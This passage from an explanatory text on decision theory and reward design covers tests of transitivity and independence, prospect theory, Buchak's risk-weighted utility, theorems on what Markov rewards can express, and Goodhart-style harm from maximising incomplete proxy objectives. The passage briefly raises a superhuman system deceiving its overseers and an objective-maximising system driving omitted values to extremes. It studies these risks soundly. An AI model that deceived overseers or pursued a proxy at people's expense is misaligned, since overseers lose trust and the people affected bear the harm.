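The psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce loops in 1969 with five gambles. These are the versions that later researchers used, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

| Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|
| 7/24 | $28.00 |
| 8/24 | $26.60 |
| 9/24 | $25.20 |
| 10/24 | $23.80 |
| 11/24 | $22.40 |

Neighbouring gambles offer nearly the same chance of winning, so a person might compare only the prizes and always choose the larger one. The chances in the top and bottom rows differ enough to notice, so she might choose the bottom row over the top, and her preferences would then form a loop.

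Tversky screened 18 volunteers and selected eight whose preferences seemed likely to form loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. He counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and he concluded that some people's preferences did form loops.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to inferring a person's preferences from their majority choices. They imagine a professor who lets a student suggest two meeting places and always picks the one closer to where she has taught that day. On any one day, distance puts all three possible places in a consistent order. Over many days, however, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds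 of the time, so her majority choices form a loop.

If a person always has some consistent order, even one that changes, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The professor passes because taking the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop in that order gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose a colleague chose the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He would fail because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. To pass, he would have to choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. A test that looked only at which option in each pair was chosen more often would have given the opposite result for both people.

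When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight volunteers, only one failed it by more than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment on 18 students without screening them, using two sets of cash gambles and one set with prizes such as film rentals. Only one student failed, and only on the two cash sets. The test is not especially lenient, since it detected 77% of simulated people who really violated the condition.

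This is good evidence that looped preferences are rare, but it doesn't show that each person has one stable utility function. A single function that falls with walking distance explains all the professor's choices. But when a student changes his mind about a gamble, nobody knows what corresponds to the professor's timetable.

Some researchers still think that people compare gambles feature by feature, as Tversky suggested. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted such a model to six repetitions of his experiment. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many of them made choices that formed loops by the majority count, as it predicted. The professor's choices also form a loop by that count, so the case for real loops depends on how much better this model fits than one in which preferences change. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts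 to reproduce Tversky's original pattern failed.

### When the answer depends on the question

Choosing and pricing often give different rankings. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

- a safe bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

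When a safe bet and a long shot are each worth about $3.85 on average, many people choose the safe bet but ask for more money to sell the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

Suppose a woman values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but prefers the safe bet when she has to choose between them. A dealer can sell her the long shot for $6, trade her the safe bet for it, and buy the safe bet back for $4. She ends up with no bet and $2 less.

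The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced these preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they say they designed their own experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid people according to their answers and tested several other explanations, but the reversals persisted and were more common with real money.

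Practice has more effect. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) still found reversals in the first round of an auction, but Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether with reducing how often reversals occurred. People may learn what they want by bidding repeatedly, or they may only learn to give matching answers, and it's hard to tell from the experiment which is happening.

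Wording can change preferences even when the method of answering stays the same. In 1981 Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that one programme would save 200 people and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group read that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. Only 22% chose the certain option, although it also meant that 200 people would live.

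Slovic and others concluded that people construct many of their preferences when asked about them. Asking for a price draws attention to the $16 prize, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. If they are right, a utility function fitted to someone's answers partly reflects how the questions were asked.

The theory is most convincing for unfamiliar choices, such as how much to charge for a bet with an 11/36 chance of winning. But people don't have to work out whether they prefer $20 to $10, and someone who has eaten liver for years probably knows whether they like it. The experiments show only that researchers can't assume people always have a ready-made ranking.

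### Letting people decline to choose

Researchers have tested completeness less than the other axioms because most experiments force people to choose. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise this method for hiding both indifference and gaps in people's preferences.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) instead let people pay a small amount to postpone choosing between a lottery and a sum of money. Somebody who already prefers one option, or is indifferent, has no reason to pay for a delay. Enough people paid that Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded preferences were significantly incomplete. But as with the choice between law and music, some of them may have had a preference they didn't yet know.

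In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let participants say that they could not rank two gambles. About 40% did so, though not often. Participants' answers became less consistent when they had to choose, as one would expect if some inconsistent choices come from gaps in people's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues made that argument about people who train language models. The result suggests that many people have such gaps, but that they make up a small part of most people's preferences, at least for gambles with modest cash prizes. Choices between careers might well produce more gaps.

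### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 as a description of how people choose, not as advice. It changes expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their total wealth. They also weight each value by a distorted version of its probability. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the value is

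V = w(p) × v(x).

In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value function is

v(x) = xᵅ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵅ for losses,

and the weighting function for gains is

w(p) = pᵞ / (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated that the exponent of the value function, α, is 0.88 and that the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is 2.25, which means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. They estimated that the probability-weighting parameter for gains, γ, is 0.61. At that value, people treat a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as if it were about 91%.

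The theory explains the common-ratio effect. With these estimates, $4,000 is worth 1.29 times as much as $3,000. If we set the value of $3,000 to 1, the four options are worth:

| Option | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

A person with these values prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This is because the drop from 100% to 80% lowers the weight by 39%, while the drop from 25% to 20% lowers it by only about 10%.

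The disease example also fits, because describing the results as lives saved or as lives lost moves the reference point. The theory still gives each option a number, V, but that number can change when only the description changes, so it is hard to treat V as a measure of what a person wants.

### What larger data sets add

A handful of famous problems can't show how well a theory works in general. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a data set of roughly 50 people's choices on each of thousands of pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks constrained to the form of existing theories, and found that the best models let a gamble's value depend on the gamble it was paired with. If people value gambles this way, even a distorted utility function can't represent their choices by giving each gamble a fixed score.

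*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for formulas that predict people's choices in 8,931 of the same problems. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, both as good compromises between simplicity and accuracy. It also found a formula that predicted the preferred gamble 82.4% of the time, compared with 82.33% for Peterson's neural version of prospect theory. The best formula uses distorted probabilities and curved utilities, as prospect theory does, but concentrates on the advantages each gamble has over the other.

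*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded a language model for reasoning that helped it predict people's choices. Prospect theory appeared in the model's reasoning for 113 problems, and expected utility theory in 19. These counts are weaker evidence for prospect theory than better predictions would be, because the model was trained on a lot of text about prospect theory and may mention it even when it doesn't help predict choices.

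The choice of problems affects the comparison too. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that researchers designed the problems in CPC18, another large data set, to bring out known departures from expected utility. A theory's failure rate on such problems is therefore weak evidence of how often it would fail in ordinary life. Even so, none of these results suggests that expected utility describes people's choices between gambles better than its rivals do.

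### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

When Allais put his choices to Savage in 1952, Savage chose A and D, which violated his own theory. He then imagined that a ticket from 1 to 100 would decide the prize, in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

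For tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. For tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Savage decided that he should therefore prefer C to D, just as he preferred A to B, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

If most people would do the same, expected utility could describe their choices poorly and still be a good account of what they want. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students. They first showed each person abstract rules, using coloured circles in place of lotteries, and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. People accepted rules such as transitivity and independence about 85% of the time. They accepted rules that demanded the opposite only about 10% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything.

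The same people then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce violations. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule beside their choices and let them change the choices, drop the rule, or leave the conflict alone:

| Rule | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Kept the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
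| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules tested | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The remaining people made some other change. These results strongly support Savage's view for transitivity, though they include only 41 violations of it. For independence, people who resolved the conflict were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, but nearly half of all people did neither. They may have been tired, since conflicts later in the session were somewhat more likely to remain, or they may have wanted to keep both the rule and their choices.

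A larger online experiment with 500 people weakens the case for independence further. When people accepted independence as a rule and then violated it, they changed their choices in about 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures were almost the same, 31% and 22%, when people accepted the opposite of independence and then violated that. Many of the people who revised their choices may therefore have been following whatever rule was on the screen.

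People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the independence rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. If violations of independence were mistakes that careful thought removes, one would expect the higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the rule less often than the lower scorers. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against concluding that violations in general are mistakes.

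Who explains the rule also matters. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments of this kind involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". When Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against independence in 1974, most of those who had violated it kept violating it.

### Buchak's defence of caring about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that some people who choose A and D have made no mistake. Expected utility theory lets a person decide how much each outcome is worth, but then requires her to average those values, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks the person may also care about how the possible outcomes are spread out, for example by giving extra importance to the worst one. The spread is a property of the whole gamble, so adding a feeling such as regret to one outcome doesn't capture it.

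In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak adds a function r, which says how much a chance of doing better counts. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(P), where P is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(P) = P, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², she gives an improvement with a 50% chance a weight of only 25%.

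Suppose that r(P) = P² and that the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 2. Then B is worth

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901,

which is less than the 1 she gets from A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She therefore chooses A and D, as Allais expected. This isn't a distortion of the probabilities. She can believe that her chance of winning is exactly 10% and still give it less weight, whereas prospect theory treats the weights as a fact about human psychology that needs no justification.

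The difficulty with Savage's tickets is that she chooses A over B, although learning whether her ticket is between 1 and 11 or between 12 and 100 could never make her prefer A. If it is between 1 and 11, A is still worth 1 to her, but B now offers a 10/11 chance of 500 million francs, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she wants to switch. If it is between 12 and 100, A and B pay the same. If she expects to be able to switch, she might even pay not to learn which group her ticket is in.

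Buchak accepts that it can be rational to turn down free information. A defender can also say that the person choosing should pick a plan before the draw and keep to it. Gustafsson rejects this reply to the money pump for independence. The argument therefore returns to whether a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which the experiments can't settle.

Her theory doesn't accommodate every violation. Someone with r(P) = P² never chooses both B and C, so the reversed pattern needs a different r. No r explains why people prefer a sure option to a gamble when told it will save 200 of 600 lives, but prefer the gamble when told the sure option will let 400 die, because the outcomes and probabilities are identical under both descriptions.

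Buchak proves that if a person's preferences satisfy a weaker set of axioms, a utility function, probabilities and a risk function together reproduce her choices. But the utility function is not enough to choose on her behalf. Someone who weighted her utilities for the three prizes by their probabilities would score A at 1 and B at 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09, and would pick B even though she prefers A.

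## Whether a single reward signal can express what people want

Even an engineer who knew someone's utility function would have to turn it into something a machine can learn from. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, engineers usually write a reward function that scores each step the system takes rather than the complete outcome. Training then pushes the system to increase the sum of these scores. The value of a whole week, which a utility function could set to any number, must therefore be the sum of the scores for the week's steps.

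The usual sum is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets 1 for each patch of dirt it picks up and −5 for each vase it breaks. Without discounting, an hour with 30 patches and one broken vase scores 25. Nobody had to score the hour as a whole, and the robot got feedback throughout.

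Most reward functions are Markov, meaning they depend only on what the system has just observed and done. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that Markov rewards fit many existing algorithms for planning and learning. These algorithms can compare courses of action from a situation without using information about how the system got there.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. If this reward hypothesis is right, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

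### The fifth axiom

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning full sequences of what the agent observed and did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and one policy ranks at least as high as another if, from some moment on, its lottery over histories always ranks at least as high as the other's. They proved that a Markov reward can reproduce a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a fifth axiom, temporal indifference. They also published the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

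The fifth axiom is easiest to understand without discounting. Suppose a woman will spend the afternoon either at the beach or at the dentist, and may have to wait an hour for a bus first. She can choose between two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin:

- Heads, she waits and then goes to the beach. Tails, she goes straight to the dentist.
- Heads, she waits and then goes to the dentist. Tails, she goes straight to the beach.

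Both lotteries give her an even chance of the beach, the dentist and the wait. They differ only in whether the wait delays the beach or the dentist. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between them, however much she prefers the beach.

This is enough to give the wait a reward of its own. The other four axioms guarantee a utility function u over histories, so her indifference means that

½u(wait, beach) + ½u(dentist) = ½u(wait, dentist) + ½u(beach).

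Rearranging gives

u(wait, beach) − u(beach) = u(wait, dentist) − u(dentist).

The wait therefore changes her utility by the same amount whatever follows it, and that amount is the reward for waiting. Every other step has a reward for the same reason, and the utility of a history is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

With discounting, the lotteries use probabilities of 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) in place of one half. If γ is 0.5, these are 2/3 and 1/3. The result is that

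u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for any step t and any history h that follows it. The theorem allows a different γ for each step. If γ is 0.5 for the wait, waiting halves the difference in utility between the beach and the dentist.

Memorylessness, an earlier condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), shows more plainly what the axiom rules out. It requires that what has already happened not change how a person ranks what may come next. Bowling and colleagues proved that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to the fifth axiom, except that it also allows γ to be greater than 1.

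Someone who normally prefers pasta to curry, but wants curry if she had pasta yesterday, violates this condition. Her preferences can still satisfy the other four axioms. But a Markov reward that ranks pasta above curry for one evening must also rank two nights of pasta above pasta followed by curry, since the first dinner adds the same reward to both totals.

### Letting the reward depend on the past

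The designer of a cooking robot could solve this problem by letting the reward depend on yesterday's dinner as well as today's. If a reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are always enough. They already provide a utility for every history, so the designer can reward each step with the change it makes:

r(t, given h) = u(h, t) − u(h).

Suppose the utility starts at 0 and is 2, 5 and 4 after three successive dinners. If each reward is the change in utility, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final utility of 4. The rewards add up to the final utility for any history that starts at 0, because the intermediate utilities cancel.

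Computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory, or a person who supplies the reward from outside, may be unable to do this. A person might, for example, find it hard to remember every dinner for years.

Adding memory does not let a reward express preferences that violate any of the first four axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that using a Markov reward requires the goal to satisfy all five. Completeness rules out goals under which a walk on the beach and a breakfast cannot be compared, and independence rules out the usual choices in the Allais paradox.

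Giving up the continuity assumption is less of a problem. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that when one concern has lexical priority, the reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority instead of a single number. They also show that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single-number reward.

### Several goals in one number

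Designers usually want a machine to do well in several respects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when one Markov reward can replace several and still rank all policies correctly. Let J₁ to Jₖ be the average totals a policy earns on k different rewards. They proved that a single reward can do this only if the ranking follows a weighted sum,

w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₖJₖ.

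The proof uses the fact that a policy's average total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions discounted. The total is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so every J is a linear function of the frequencies. If the single reward ranks policies by J₁ to Jₖ alone, two policies that tie on all of them must also tie on the single reward. Because the single reward's total is also linear in the frequencies, this means it must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ.

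Suppose a robot hands out four grapes, one at a time, to two children, Ann and Ben. One reward signal gives 1 for each grape Ann gets, and another gives 1 for each grape Ben gets. The designer wants the child with fewer grapes to have as many as possible, so the right choice depends on what the children have already received. If Ann has two and Ben has one, the last grape should go to Ben.

If the robot sees only the grape in its hand, a single Markov reward can do no more than assign a fixed number to each action, a for Ann and b for Ben:

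| Ann's grapes | Ben's grapes | Smaller share | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4a |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2a + 2b |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4b |

The total for equal shares is the average of the other two totals, so it can't be higher than both. If a and b are equal, the robot has no reason to share the grapes equally. If they differ, it gives every grape to the same child.

A reward that depends on earlier steps solves this. The designer can reward the robot each time the smaller share grows. Giving grapes to Ann, Ben, Ben and Ann, in that order, then earns rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, while giving all four to Ann earns nothing.

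But Skalse and Abate's own version of the worst-case goal is harder to express. They average each reward first and then take the smaller average. Suppose the robot tosses a coin once and gives all four grapes to the winner. Each child gets two on average, so the policy scores 2, although one child always gets nothing. Giving everything to Ann or everything to Ben scores 0. A mixture of two equally bad options is therefore better than either, which violates independence. Even a reward that depends on the full history can't reproduce this ranking.

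Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward also can't express lexical priority, meeting as many thresholds as possible, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum. The exceptions are cases where the extra rewards make no real difference. For example, the worst-case goal reduces to one reward if that reward's total is always the lowest.

Bowling and colleagues show that preferences that include a limit on an average can also violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Driving fast gives 10 trips a day and uses 12 litres, while driving slowly gives 6 trips and uses 8 litres. The company prefers driving slowly, because driving fast breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi goes out at all. Driving fast then averages 5 trips and 6 litres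 a day, and driving slowly averages 3 trips and 4 litres. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers driving fast. This violates independence, because combining both options with the same chance of a day off should not change which one the company prefers.

### Combining several people's utilities

Skalse and Abate's theorem extends a result about groups of people that Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

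1. Each person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

The group's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every lottery over them. Skalse and Abate had to prove their version separately, because a machine may face infinitely many histories and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

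The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because its premises include no comparison between one person's gains and another's. As with the two travellers, "Ann and Ben count equally" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a common scale. The third premise even permits a negative weight, since a group that ranked lotteries by Ann's utility minus Ben's would satisfy it. The weights must be positive if we also assume that the group prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Harsanyi also needed utilities that measure wellbeing on a scale common to everyone to reach utilitarianism.

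A concern for fairness is hard to reconcile with the premises themselves. The parent who would rather toss a coin for her one ticket than choose between Ann and Ben can satisfy the second premise only if the description of each outcome includes whether a fair toss decided it. But then she may violate the third. If the children care only about who goes, both are indifferent between Ann going after a fair toss and Ann going because the parent picked her, but the parent is not. She satisfies all three premises only if at least one of the children cares how she decided.

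Developers face the same problem when they train a system on many people's judgements. They often fit a single reward model to choices between pairs of answers, on the assumption that people choose x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Suppose 60 people think answer x is better by 1 unit, while 40 think answer y is better by 10, on a scale that everyone accepts. If everyone is weighted equally, y is better by 400 − 60 = 340 units in total. But if each person always picks the answer they prefer, x wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them gives r(x) − r(y) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model ranks x higher because the comparisons show which answer each person prefers, but not by how much.

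If people instead made random errors in the way the formula assumes, the 60 would choose x only 73% of the time and the 40 would almost never choose it. Answer x would then win about 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model would rank y higher. The same 100 people, with the same preferences, can produce opposite rankings depending on how consistently they answer. Neither fitted reward shows that a large minority strongly prefers y. Learning several utility functions, as Benavoli and colleagues propose for a single person, could represent that disagreement.

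*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that many reward models assign a number to each step, so their designers also implicitly assume that a Markov reward can express the task. That assumption would be wrong if the people judging the grape robot wanted it to keep the shares equal.

### Risk, and what the agent could have done

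A Markov reward usually can't represent a dislike of monetary risk, although a utility function can. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only in unit and starting point. A designer therefore can't find a second reward whose total is, say, the square root or logarithm of the first's.

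Suppose a trading program works for a woman whose utility is the square root of her total earnings. The first $100 adds 10 to her utility, and the second adds only about 4.1. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so if that step shows only a $100 gain, both gains must get the same score. The restriction on the discount factor matters little, since engineers typically set it to 0.9 or more.

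The problem disappears in environments where the program can reach each situation in only one way. The situation then determines what the program has earned so far, and the reward can take that into account. Skalse and Abate think this is of little practical use, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one.

Memory is enough for the woman with the square-root utility because her preferences satisfy the first four axioms, but it is not enough for every kind of caution. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2 and scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of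 1 and scores 1. So the best policy requires the agent to remember its first reward.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that adding the first reward to what the agent observes solves the problem. This lets a reward single out the best policy, but it doesn't reproduce the designer's ranking. The designer gives a guaranteed total of 1 a score of 1 and a guaranteed total of 2 a score of 2, but gives an even gamble between them 0.75, less than either. That violates independence, so no reward can produce this ranking, whether or not the agent observes the first reward.

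Some instructions concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which the agent can obey without ever going back. They proved that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible.

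For example, the designer of a cleaning robot could list every room whose door locks from the outside and penalise the robot for entering, but the list would be wrong in another building. This matters if engineers train the robot in a simulation that differs slightly from the real building. Skalse and Abate sketch, but have not tested, a solution in which the robot also learns how easily it could get back from each place and receives less reward in places it couldn't get back from.

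### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends a different hypothesis, although Sutton co-wrote it. The paper proposes that a system which maximises reward in a rich enough environment will develop the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned new openings and how to play safe when ahead from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

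On this view, the choice of reward may hardly matter for intelligence. Silver and colleagues imagine a system that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents need several separate rewards. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But an agent with one reward has to combine its goals into one number, and a weighted sum can miss good compromises. For example, no weighted average ranked the teaching career first, though it scored 0.45 on both of the woman's utility functions.

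Separate rewards also make it easier to change priorities. Suppose a family wants its cleaning robot to be fast, then has a baby and wants the robot to be quiet. If the robot has learned about speed and noise separately, it can switch to a quieter policy almost at once, but if it has only received a weighted sum of the two rewards, it must learn again.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution favours reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and the value of food relative to water changes with how hungry or thirsty they are. This shows that a fixed exchange rate between food and water would fail. It doesn't show that a single reward would fail, because a single reward can give food a higher score when the animal is hungry, as long as hunger is part of what the animal senses.

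Vamplew and colleagues' case for keeping people in control is stronger. They imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system keeps its objectives separate, it can recognise the trade-off as unfamiliar and ask a person or shut down. It can also explain afterwards which objective it sacrificed and what it would have done with other priorities. They worry that the pebble collector could be dangerous, and they admit that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers even if it had several objectives.

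The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The pebble collector might become extremely capable even if nobody cares about pebbles, so limits on what a reward can express don't refute the hypothesis about intelligence. But Silver and colleagues also remark in passing that a single reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which is generally true only if the reward can depend on the past. Vamplew and colleagues still need a rule for choosing when the objectives conflict. If the resulting preferences satisfy the first four axioms, a single reward with enough memory could reproduce them, though separate objectives would still be easier for people to inspect and adjust.

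### One policy or a ranking of all of them

Silver and colleagues write that a suitable reward can in principle produce any behaviour. Skalse and Abate find that a Markov reward can express almost none of the goals that are multi-objective, risk-averse or dependent on what the agent could have done. These claims are compatible because singling out one policy is much easier than ranking all policies correctly.

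A reward signal can single out any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. The agent gets a reward of 0 when it does what the policy prescribes and −1 when it does anything else, so only that policy never loses a point. This is similar to Shah's construction, in which any behaviour maximises some utility function. It is similarly unhelpful, because a designer who can write this reward already knows what the agent should do in every situation.

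It also ranks imperfect policies badly. If a designer uses this reward for a self-driving car, then, ignoring discounting, a car that makes ten needless lane changes scores −10, while one that drives through a red light once scores −1. Skalse and Abate point out that training often can't find the best policy in a complex environment. The ranking of imperfect policies then matters, because training will produce one of them.

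The designer could fix this example by setting a penalty of 1,000 for running a red light. But if safety has lexical priority over comfort, so that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in comfort, no penalty is large enough to make the reward rank every policy correctly. With finitely many situations and actions, a large enough penalty does make the right policy rank first, but training may miss that policy and find only two others, which the reward ranks in the wrong order.

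A Markov reward can't express every preference, even when only the best policies matter. Suppose a designer wants a robot to go round a track in either direction without ever turning back. If a reward makes both directions optimal, it also makes any mixture of them optimal, including one that turns back at every corner. Nor can a Markov reward make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if that mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives axioms for agents that randomise. It applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own randomness.

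A reward may not need to rank every policy correctly, since a few mistakes in ranking policies that training would never produce do no harm. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose by using the Markov reward closest to what they want.

More expressive alternatives also have drawbacks. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, several rewards at once, formulas in temporal logic and reward machines, which give a reward function a limited memory. Temporal logic and reward machines can each express tasks that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current technique can, in general, optimise objectives stated with the most expressive methods.

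## How much an objective must say before it is safe to maximise

The limits on Markov rewards would matter even to a designer who knew exactly what she wanted. Most designers don't, so their objectives contain only the part of people's values that someone has written down or a system has learned from examples. Such an objective is a proxy for what the designer wants. If a true utility function exists and the proxy resembles it, how bad is it to maximise the proxy?

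One pessimistic answer is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed an early version in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy. Exam results, for example, may be good evidence of how much a school's pupils have learned. But if the school's funding depends on the results, teachers may raise them not only by teaching better but also by drilling past papers or persuading weak pupils not to sit the exam. High results are then weaker evidence of learning.

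The law doesn't quantify this harm, and the pupils may still learn more than they did before. But two theorems give conditions under which maximising a proxy makes the designer worse off than doing nothing.

### Objectives that leave something out

The broom flooded the workshop because its objective did not mention flooding. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study such omissions in general. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point nobody can increase one without reducing another. A robot maximises an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

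Russell wrote that variables left out of an objective often go to extreme values. In this model, if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute its objective omits will always be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still trade a little of that attribute for a higher score.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the limited resource is that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing:

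| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
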